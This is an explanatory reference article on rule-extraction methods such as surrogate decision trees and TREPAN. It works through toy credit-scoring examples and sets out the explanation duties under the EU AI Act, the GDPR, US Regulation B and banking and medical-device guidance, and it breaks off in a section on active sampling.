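# Choosing a rule-extraction technique for regulated AI: fidelity, readability and auditability

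## What rule extraction is and how its results are judged

Rule extraction methods describe the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model in statements that people can read, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, the output is this". The model itself is unchanged and still produces the decisions. Researchers have published such methods since 1988, first for small neural networks and later for deep networks and tree ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many decision trees). The methods matter most where an organisation has to explain individual decisions to the people affected, as in credit, insurance and medicine.

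*Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano from July 2026, formally defines extraction after training. A procedure qualifies if it leaves the network unchanged and returns a symbolic object, such as a rule set or a tree, that has an explicit meaning people can interpret and whose predictions approximate the network's on a target distribution. The target distribution matters because rules that describe a model well for last year's applicants may describe it badly for next year's.

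### Why an organisation keeps a model that it cannot read

The usual reason for using an opaque model instead of a readable one is accuracy. No learning method is best for every problem, but *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) cites studies in which neural networks predicted better than the readable methods of the time. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off that many practitioners have observed, in which the models that predict best tend to be the hardest to interpret. Other researchers regard this trade-off as a myth. The dispute matters in practice because a lender that can find an equally accurate readable model does not need rule extraction.

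Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next layer. A single weight is easy to understand, but even the networks of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands. Networks are also hard to read because the effect of one input depends on the others. Craven notes that a property meaningful to a doctor or loan officer may be spread across many units, each of which also plays a part in other properties. Tree ensembles are hard to read for a different reason. Anyone can read one of the trees, but the output depends on all of them together.

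### What an extracted rule looks like

Craven gives a case small enough to check by hand. A network has five yes/no inputs, here called A to E, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 9. These rules describe it:

- yes, if A, B and C hold;
- yes, if A and B hold and E does not;
- yes, if A and C hold and E does not.

The rule with A, B and not E is always right, because the weights of A and B already sum to 10 and C and D can't lower that sum. Without the condition on E, the rule would sometimes fail, since E could lower the sum to 6. The rules reproduce the network's output on all 32 possible inputs.

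Income and blood pressure are not yes/no inputs. Rules over such features normally cut them at thresholds, and then exactness tends to go. A small credit scorer makes this visible. It has two features, x1 and x2, each spread evenly from 0 to 1 and independent of the other, and it approves an application if

0.6 × x1 + 0.4 × x2 > 0.5.

Half of all applicants pass. One applicant, at (0.4, 0.6), scores 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and the scorer refuses the application. Because we know how the scorer works, we can check any extracted rule against it, although one line of arithmetic doesn't need rule extraction.

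The rule "approve if x1 exceeds 0.5" refuses the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), as the scorer does, but it also refuses an applicant at (0.4, 0.8), whom the scorer approves with a score of 0.56. The rule and the scorer can disagree only when x1 is between one sixth and five sixths. Outside that range, x1 alone determines the scorer's decision, and the rule always matches it. Adding more threshold rules would reduce the error but not eliminate it, because the scorer's boundary is a slanted line and threshold rules can only follow it in steps.

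### Three families of technique

A surrogate decision tree is a readable tree trained to copy the model. The analyst feeds the model many cases, records its outputs, and trains the tree on those outputs instead of the true answers. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is then an if-then rule (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019, *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*). Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced the best-known early example, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The method is attractive because a single tree represents the whole model. However, the tree may have to grow so deep and wide to match the model that it is no longer easy to read, a persistent difficulty that Stan and colleagues document across their corpus.

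Some rules use named concepts instead of raw inputs such as pixels. A dermatologist can dispute the rule "if the border is irregular and the colour is uneven, refer the patient", but a rule about the brightness of individual pixels would be useless to her. One component predicts the concepts from the image or from the model's internal activations, and the rules then use only those concepts. An error can therefore come from either the prediction of "irregular border" or the rule that relies on it. Some of these systems, including concept bottleneck models, have the concept layer built in from the start, so strictly speaking they are readable by design and don't involve rule extraction.

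Gradient-based analysis produces attributions rather than rules. A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly, and methods built on gradients give each feature a number, called an attribution, for its share in one output. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), measured against a baseline applicant with zero on both features, the attributions are 0.24 and 0.24. Both features contributed equally to the score, but the attributions contain no condition or threshold, so nobody could apply them to the next applicant. Attributions become rules only after an analyst or an algorithm uses them to select features and then finds conditions on those features. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists attribution as one approach to building rules, alongside search, induced models and optimisation.

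### Access to the model, and the scope of the explanation

Pedagogical extraction uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while decompositional extraction also reads its weights or activations. The classic decompositional method derives rules for each unit of a network and then combines them by substitution. For example, if the output fires when any of three hidden units fires, replacing each hidden unit with its own rule over the inputs gives rules from input to output. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents a more recent decompositional algorithm, which turns a network into a tree whose tests combine several features. Eclectic methods, a mixed class, examine the units but produce input-to-output rules directly. Both eclectic and decompositional methods need more than a query interface, so anyone negotiating access with a vendor can treat them alike.

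Inspecting a network's weights can show for certain whether an extracted rule is correct. Duch's teaching notes *Understanding the data* describe a pedagogical method called RULENEG, which takes one case, flips each input in turn, and keeps as conditions the inputs whose flipping changes the output. In Craven's network, a case where A, B and C hold and D and E do not has a weighted sum of 14. Only flipping A brings the sum below the threshold, so RULENEG returns "yes, if A holds". This rule is wrong because A alone gives a sum of 6, which is also below the threshold. An analyst who can see the weights finds the mistake at once, while one who can only query the network has to think of a query that exposes it.

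Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, while a local explanation covers one decision. An attribution is local. A surrogate tree is global, but the path an applicant follows through it can serve as a local explanation. The older literature can use these terms differently. Craven uses "global" for methods that link inputs directly to outputs and "local" for methods that work unit by unit.

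### The 1995 taxonomy

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) feared that neural networks would never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* set out the five-dimension scheme that most later work uses to sort its methods.

| Dimension | What it records | Why it matters for a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rule format | Threshold conditions, "at least M of these N conditions", slanted (oblique) inequalities, fuzzy terms such as "income is high" | An oblique rule can match the example scorer exactly; threshold rules are easier to apply by eye |
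| Access to internals | Inputs and outputs alone, or weights and activations too | A vendor may offer only a query interface |
| Portability | Whether the method depends on a particular architecture or training regime | A method that alters training produces a new model |
| Rule quality | Accuracy, fidelity, consistency, comprehensibility | These are the measures that most papers report |
| Algorithmic complexity | How the computation grows with the size of the problem | Shortcuts that save computing can cost quality |

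Work by Schaaf and colleagues shows why portability matters. They add a penalty during training that pushes a network towards decision boundaries that small trees can copy, and they report smaller trees and higher fidelity as a result. This suits a team still building its model, but a hospital with an approved model in service would have to retrain it and get it approved again.

The number of possible rules also limits extraction. With n yes/no features, there are 3ⁿ possible rules that join conditions with "and", because each feature can be required to be true, required to be false or left out. For 20 features, that is nearly 3.5 billion rules. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method capped the number of conditions per rule, but Craven points out that this cap can let through rules that are too general. Gallant's alternative accepts only valid rules, but they may be narrower than necessary.

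*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) defines four measures of rule quality. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the rules agree with the model. Consistency means that rules extracted under different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

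Zhou argues that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. Suppose the scorer refuses the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), who would in fact have repaid the loan. A rule that also refuses her is faithful to the scorer but inaccurate, and no rule can be both faithful and accurate on a case that the model gets wrong. Zhou therefore separates two goals. Someone who uses a network only to obtain a good, readable classifier should ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should ignore the accuracy of the rules, and should even distrust rules that are more accurate than the network, since they cannot be describing how it works. A regulated firm that keeps its model in service has the second goal. It still has to test the model itself for accuracy, but high accuracy in the extracted rules does not make up for low fidelity.

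### What a regulated setting adds

The 1995 measures came out of research on algorithms and are not enough for a regulated system. Fidelity compares only outputs. Where income and savings rise and fall together, a rule about savings can match a model that relies on income in nearly every case, but an applicant who asks for the reason will get the wrong one. Internal fidelity is stricter and requires the rules to reach their outputs on the same basis as the model. Consistency has a similar limitation, because one extraction may produce the rule about savings and the next a rule about income, with hardly any difference in their classifications. Stability measures how much the rules themselves change when someone repeats the extraction with new samples, new random seeds or slightly different data.

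Readability likewise goes beyond comprehensibility, as it is how well a stated audience can follow the rules and use them correctly. Only a test with that audience can establish this. Stan and colleagues warn that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation interpretable, because much depends on its logical form, its size, and how the rules are grouped and named. A loan officer may be unable to follow ten short rules over obscure variables but cope well with twenty over familiar ones.

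Auditability, which has no counterpart among the five dimensions, means that an independent reviewer can reproduce the rules, trace a given decision to them and test them. For the example scorer, the reviewer would rerun the extraction from the recorded data and settings, find the rule that covers the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), and test that rule on fresh cases. A modular audit does this for one part of the system at a time. In the dermatology example, the reviewer would first compare the "irregular border" predictions with specialists' labels, then check whether the rules over the concepts are sound.

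Validation cost is a broader criterion than the older one of algorithmic complexity. It includes computing time and the labour, data and access needed to show that the rules are good enough, both at the start and after each change to the model. A method that runs in seconds may still be expensive if it depends on concept labels that only specialists can supply.

### What the research literature consists of

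Ciatto and colleagues counted 132 extraction methods, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers on feedforward networks alone. Many of those papers date from the 1990s, before interest faded and then revived with deep learning. The most recent review, by Stan and colleagues, included 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 (29%) extract symbolic explanations from a finished network, 71 (26%) inject symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 (45%) build neural and symbolic parts together from the start. Since 2020, extraction has levelled off while injection and hybrids have grown, so much of the newer work is of limited help to a lender whose model is already running.

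These shares come from a sample of the literature. The search covered only English-language work from highly ranked venues, and software then picked 535 representative reports out of 3,749 for closer assessment, with a slight preference for variety. The review also covers only deep learning, so it mostly excludes rule extraction from tree ensembles.

Rule sets and decision trees are the most common form of explanation in the corpus, but evaluation methods vary between papers, and only a minority of studies connect their explanations to a policy or a risk control. Few studies involve human subjects. A lender comparing techniques will therefore find fidelity figures much more easily than evidence that loan officers applied the rules correctly.

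## What laws and supervisors require an explanation to show

A lender owes explanations to several people who need different things. A refused applicant wants the reason for one decision, the loan officer has to know when to distrust the model's output, and a supervisor asks whether the model as a whole is sound. Choosing a technique therefore starts with listing the lender's duties to explain and, for each one, who receives the explanation, whether it concerns one decision or the whole model, and when it is due.

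Regulators define explainability differently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, collects several definitions. US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. A list of forty rules over raw inputs might meet the first definition but would probably fail the second.

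### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its explanation duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring of individuals and pricing in life and health insurance. Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, if they need a third-party conformity assessment. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

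*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sorts the Act's explainability requirements into technical documentation, instructions for use, and explanations for the people affected. Under Article 11, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that authorities can check compliance. Annex IV lists its contents, which include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Authorities need an account of the whole model, and they can cope with a long one. Article 12 adds that the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Without these logs, a reviewer may be unable to find the inputs behind a disputed decision, though the logs alone don't explain it.

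Article 13 requires the system's operation to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and requires the provider to supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 14, the staff who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Even a readable explanation would defeat the purpose of Article 14 if it led a loan officer to accept every output.

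Article 86 protects the person on the receiving end. She can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right has limits:

- it covers Annex III uses only, so a patient gets nothing from it merely because a medical device falls under Annex I;
- the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights;
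- it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

Because the duty falls on the deployer, a bank that bought its scoring model has to explain decisions even though the vendor holds the weights. The bank should negotiate its level of access in the purchase contract, since that determines whether it can use decompositional extraction.

None of these articles mentions fidelity or stability as a measure of explanations. Sovrano and colleagues, one of whom is a legal expert, derived such properties from the wording and purpose of each provision. They treat stability and faithfulness, which is close to internal fidelity, as necessary under every provision. On their reading, an Article 86 explanation should be short and need not cover the model's full rationale, while the Article 11 documentation must be complete and detailed. No court has tested this interpretation, but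 it plausibly means that a firm should expect to produce two explanations from the same model and check that they agree, because one surrogate tree is unlikely to be both complete enough for the technical file and short enough for an applicant.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the Act's classification rules, its requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers, including Articles 11 to 14. These provisions will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products such as medical devices.

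Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and the Omnibus did not amend it, so on its face it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether a refused applicant can already rely on it, because the right concerns only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III uses as high-risk does not start until December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk rules begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender whose scorer entered service in 2025 may therefore have no obligations under these provisions until it redesigns the scorer. This favours extracting rules from the finished model, because retraining it with a penalty like that of Schaaf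 and colleagues might count as a significant change and trigger all the high-risk duties, including a conformity assessment.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus lets companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million use the simplified form of the Annex IV documentation, previously reserved for small and medium-sized firms. The European Union also empowered the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for medical devices where sector law already gives equivalent protection, so device makers can't yet know exactly which documentation duties they will face in 2028.

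### Data protection law and the refused customer

EU lenders are already subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example, if a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the company normally has one month to reply.

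Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons for a particular result. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using personal data to reach that result. A complex formula does not meet this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection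 authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" come closer to a demand for internal fidelity than anything else in these laws.

The Court's suggestion also requires more of a rule than matching the model's output, as the refused applicant at (0.4, 0.6) shows. She would be approved if x1 rose above about 0.43 or x2 rose above 0.65, with the other input unchanged. The rule "approve if x1 exceeds 0.5" matches the model's refusal, but she would conclude from it that she must raise x1 by 0.1, about three times the increase she needs, and that x2 makes no difference. A lender that intends to explain decisions this way has to test its rules on small changes to each applicant's inputs as well as on the actual inputs.

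Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it leaves a gap where a loan officer really makes the decision and the score is only one input. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which treats producing a credit score as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

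### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have for decades required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A creditor must notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A statement that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not enough.

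The official commentary to Regulation B is more concrete than any of the European texts. If a creditor uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate to factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. It doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them, but describes two acceptable ones. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, which can be taken over all applicants or over those who only just passed.

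Applied to the example scorer, the first method identifies x1 as the one reason for the refusal. The average applicant, at (0.5, 0.5), receives 0.30 from x1 and 0.20 from x2. The refused applicant receives 0.24 from each, so she is 0.06 below average on x1 and 0.04 above it on x2. Against a baseline of zero, her two attributions were equal, and a lender using them would have had no principal reason to give, or would have cited x2, which helped her. The choice of baseline therefore has legal consequences for a US lender.

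The example scorer is a simple sum in which each feature has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so the lender must first compute an equivalent, by attribution or from a surrogate, and Regulation B does not specify a method. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, said in its 2022 and 2023 circulars on complex algorithms that a creditor may not excuse vague reasons by pointing to the opacity of its own model. A circular only interprets the rule, and the Bureau can withdraw one without changing the regulation. A lender should therefore base its process on the regulation and its commentary, and confirm that the circulars are still in effect before citing them.

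### Model risk guidance for US banks

Bank supervisors are less concerned with the individual applicant than with losses from poorly understood models. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance banks had followed since 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

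The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. In its covering letter, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC words this slightly more narrowly, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. In a footnote to the guidance, the agencies keep their power to act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that cannot explain its credit refusals would still be accountable for them under Regulation B.

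The scope includes AI models other than generative and agentic AI, which are excluded because the agencies consider them too new and too changeable. It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but not a language model that drafts the refusal letters. The definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based processes if they have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. An extracted rule set runs deterministically, but an analyst derived it statistically from a statistical model, so a bank that relies on such rules would be prudent to validate them too.

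The Federal Reserve keeps the three parts of validation from the older guidance: conceptual soundness, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and ongoing monitoring. Explainability appears once, under conceptual soundness. Where examining a model's theoretical construction is impractical, a bank may use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Rule extraction fits this description, but so does comparing a network with a simple regression, which explains nothing about the network. Validation normally takes place before a model is first used. The same principles apply to vendor models, even when the vendor withholds code, data or method.

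Since the change, US bank supervisors ask for less. In a 2025 review, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cited a 2021 OCC handbook that required banks to determine whether a model's level of explainability suited its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds that handbook. Orrick also finds less emphasis on validators' independence, since the quality of a validation now depends more on its rigour than on reporting lines. The agencies have announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

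### Supervisors elsewhere, and what they doubt about explanations

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few explicitly mention explainability, but most imply it, for instance where regulators expect the board to understand a model or require documentation of its logic and limits. The guidelines differ most on vendor models. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate a vendor model on the best information available. Under the Emirati standards, a model that the firm does not fully understand is not fit for purpose. Half of the firms in a 2024 British survey said they only partially understood their AI technologies, mainly because of third-party models, so many of them would struggle to meet the Emirati standards.

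The most useful part of the paper is its account of why a supervisor might reject an explanation. The explanation may not reflect how the model actually decided. It may change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail on a wider population. It can also be plausible but wrong, and there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. A high fidelity figure does not rule out the first two problems, which concern internal fidelity and stability.

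In response, the authors propose changes to the guidelines. For critical decisions, supervisors could require either a model that people can read directly or sufficiently informative explanations, probably from several methods, since one may not serve every audience. They could also require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler models in a range of scenarios. If the advantage is clear and the gap in explainability is small, a supervisor could grant a waiver. The conditions would be frequent tests of stability and repeatability, continuous monitoring, human oversight, and an automatic mechanism that stops the model in extreme conditions. The authors suggest tighter limits for capital calculations, such as allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure.

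These are proposals, and the paper does not represent the views of the Bank for International Settlements. They rest on the assumption that complex models predict better, which Canada's bank supervisor has questioned in joint work with the Global Risk Institute. A firm that chose a technique with weaker explanations would need to do more testing and monitoring, so validation would use up part of the money it saved on extraction.

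Insurance supervisors come closest to naming techniques. In a 2025 application paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations of outcomes, especially where an AI system materially affects consumers or an insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones. It could also allow a complex model only when it is paired with tools such as Shapley values, which divide an output among the input features, or LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. The insurer has to recognise the limits of these tools, and should consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the tools fall short. If it cannot achieve the desired explainability, it should adopt and document guardrails and human oversight.

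The association's sample explanation for a customer attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. This is easy to read but does not show what would lower the premium, the kind of information the Court of Justice had in mind for credit. An insurer subject to both regimes would need to add a rule or a "what if" statement.

### Medical devices

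In medicine, the explanation goes first to a clinician, who has to decide whether to trust an output for a particular patient. In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information to the relevant audiences, including a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. Because of the words "when available", a manufacturer of an opaque device can follow the principles by reporting well on performance and limitations. The principles are not binding, and they leave the choice of technique to the manufacturer. In the European Union, by contrast, from August 2028 the provider of a high-risk device will have to give hospitals the information staff need to interpret its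 output.

### No prescribed technique and no fidelity threshold

None of these texts prescribes an explanation method or sets a minimum fidelity, and the insurance supervisors name tools only as examples. The texts do rule out some explanations. A bare formula is not enough under the GDPR, nor is "your score was too low" under Regulation B. A legal threshold for fidelity would be hard to write while researchers have no agreed measure of correctness. The technical standards being prepared for the AI Act might supply more definite tests before December 2027, but until they do, each firm has to set its own threshold and record why it suits the use.

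The fidelity threshold cannot be a single average. Suppose a surrogate tree agrees with a credit model in 95% of cases. This may be adequate for describing the model in a technical file, if the file reports the other 5%. But among 10,000 applicants, the tree gives a different outcome from the model for 500, and Regulation B makes no exception for them. A lender that takes its reasons from the tree must detect each disagreement before sending the notice and explain those cases another way.

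The table lists the duties in a form that a firm can adapt. For Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86, the properties follow Sovrano and colleagues' interpretation, with readability for staff added. The other properties are inferences from the wording of each text.

| Duty | Audience | Scope | When due | Property needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities and conformity assessors | Whole model | Before marketing, then kept current | Internal fidelity, completeness, detail, stability |
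| AI Act, Article 12 | Reviewers | Individual events | Throughout the system's life | Traceability, as part of auditability |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Staff who use or oversee the system | Both | With the system and during use | Internal fidelity, stability, reasonable completeness, readability for staff |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | One decision | After the decision, on request | Internal fidelity, stability, brevity |
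| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected | One decision | Normally within a month of a request | Internal fidelity, plain language, correctness under small changes |
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | One decision | With the refusal notice, or on request | Specific principal reasons from factors actually scored |
| SR 26-2 (not binding) | Bank validators and examiners | Whole model | Usually before first use, then monitored | Evidence of conceptual soundness; interpretability measures are optional |
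| Insurance supervisors' application paper (guidance) | Supervisors, auditors, policyholders | Both | No fixed time | Depth suited to the audience, stated limits |
| FDA transparency principles (not binding) | Clinicians, patients and other users | Both | Throughout the device's life | Readability; the device's logic when available |

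## Extracting a surrogate decision tree

Building a surrogate tree requires only outputs from the model, so a bank can build one even for a vendor's scoring model whose weights it never sees. The analyst makes several choices that can each change the resulting rules. To reproduce the tree, a reviewer needs a record of every choice.

### The procedure

1. Choose an input distribution. This decides which cases the tree has to match. Past applications are the obvious source, but there are often too few of them, so many methods fit a statistical distribution to the real cases and draw artificial ones from it.
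2. Label the samples with the model's outputs, not the true outcomes.
3. Grow the tree. The algorithm starts with all samples in one group, tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the cut that leaves the two new groups most uniform in their outputs. It then repeats this inside each group.
4. Prune. The analyst removes branches that do not improve agreement with the model on samples held back from step 3. Many methods cap the size of the tree in advance instead.
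5. Convert paths to rules. Joining the conditions on a path with "and" gives one rule per leaf, as the end points of a tree are called. Redundant conditions drop out, so "x1 > 0.2 and x1 > 0.5" becomes "x1 > 0.5". Every applicant satisfies exactly one rule, which makes decisions easy to trace.

A common measure of uniformity in step 3 is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the outputs' squared shares. The example scorer approves half of all applicants, so the impurity starts at 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Cutting x1 at 0.5 gives two groups in which five sixths of the applicants share an output, and the impurity falls to 0.28. Cutting x2 at 0.5 instead would lower the impurity only to 0.44, so the algorithm cuts x1 first.

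The choice of input distribution affects how accurate the extracted rules are. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tested rule extraction without the original data. They drew each feature at random between its minimum and maximum, labelled these samples with a neural network, and extracted rules from them. On ordinary patients from three medical datasets, these rules were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate than rules extracted with the real data, across all nine comparisons. This is probably because the rules had to match the network in regions where its training data included few real patients. A bank that can only query a vendor's model would do better to sample from its own applicants than from every possible combination of inputs.

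### Size against fidelity in the example scorer

The example scorer is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how large a surrogate tree has to be. It approves an applicant when x1 exceeds 5/6 − (2/3) × x2, a threshold that falls from 5/6 to 1/6 as x2 rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a tree cuts x2 into k equal bands and splits each band once on x1, which gives 2k leaves. Within a band, the scorer's threshold on x1 moves by 2/(3k), and the best cut is halfway along that range. The tree and the scorer then disagree in two small triangles, one on each side of the cut. Each triangle measures 1/(2k) along x2 and 1/(3k) along x1, so its area is 1/(12k²). The k bands contain 2k triangles, with a total area of 2k × 1/(12k²) = 1/(6k). Applicants are spread evenly, so the tree and the scorer disagree on 1/(6k) of them.

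The table also shows each tree's decision for the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), whom the scorer refuses. At x2 = 0.6, the scorer's threshold on x1 is 0.433.

| Leaves | Fidelity | Tree's threshold on x1 at x2 = 0.6 | Tree's output for (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.3% | 0.500 | Refuse |
| 4 | 91.7% | 0.333 | Approve |
| 8 | 95.8% | 0.417 | Refuse |
| 16 | 97.9% | 0.458 | Refuse |

The four-leaf tree has half as many disagreements with the scorer as the two-leaf tree, but it misclassifies this applicant, whom the two-leaf tree classifies correctly. A lender using the four-leaf tree could not give her a reason for the refusal, because the tree classifies her as approved. The eight-leaf tree correctly classifies her as refused, but it wrongly implies that raising x1 to 0.42 would get her approved. Her score would then be 0.492, which is still a refusal.

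Halving the disagreement doubles the number of leaves. Fidelity of 99% takes 34 leaves, and 99.9% takes 334. The number grows faster with more features. With a third feature in the weighted sum, the tree would have to cut both x2 and x3 into k bands, giving 2k² leaves, so halving the disagreement would take four times as many.

A real algorithm would do worse than the table because it chooses one cut at a time and never revises earlier cuts. It would first cut x1 at 0.5, and the best four-leaf tree that starts with this cut has a fidelity of 88.9%, compared with 91.7% for the banded tree.

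### TREPAN

In an ordinary tree algorithm, every split divides the available samples, so the lowest splits rest on very few cases. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method, avoids this by generating artificial cases before it splits a node. It makes cases that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node and labels them with the network's outputs. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases for every split, however deep the node.

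TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order. It always expands the node where there is most fidelity to gain, measured as

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the agreement with the network among them. A node that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives only 10% but matches on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. This makes a size limit less harmful, because the most valuable splits come early. Growth also stops at any node where, with high probability, nearly all cases have the same output.

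The splits can be "m-of-n" tests, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and keeps adding conditions while this improves the split, each time leaving m unchanged or raising it by one. The three rules for Craven's five-input network, from the start of this reference, are equivalent to "A holds, and at least two of B, C and not-E hold". A tree needs only two splits to express this with m-of-n tests, compared with six if each split tests a single condition.

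Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems. The networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units, and the trees had at most 15 splits. The last column gives a comparison with C4.5, a standard tree algorithm trained on the true answers.

| Problem | Features | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN splits | TREPAN conditions | C4.5 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
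| DNA promoters | 57 | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The trees are small and were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems. But a fidelity of 85.7% means the tree contradicts the network in one case out of seven, too often for a lender to use its reasons without checking them. The number of splits also slightly understates the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because a single split can contain several conditions. On the protein problem, ten splits contain 36 conditions, and a reader has to count how many of them a case meets.

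### Active sampling

TREPAN draws each feature separately when it generates artificial cases. Even if income and savings rise and fall together among real applicants, TREPAN will still produce artificial applicants with almost no income and very large savings, and the tree may use splits to match the model's behaviour for them.

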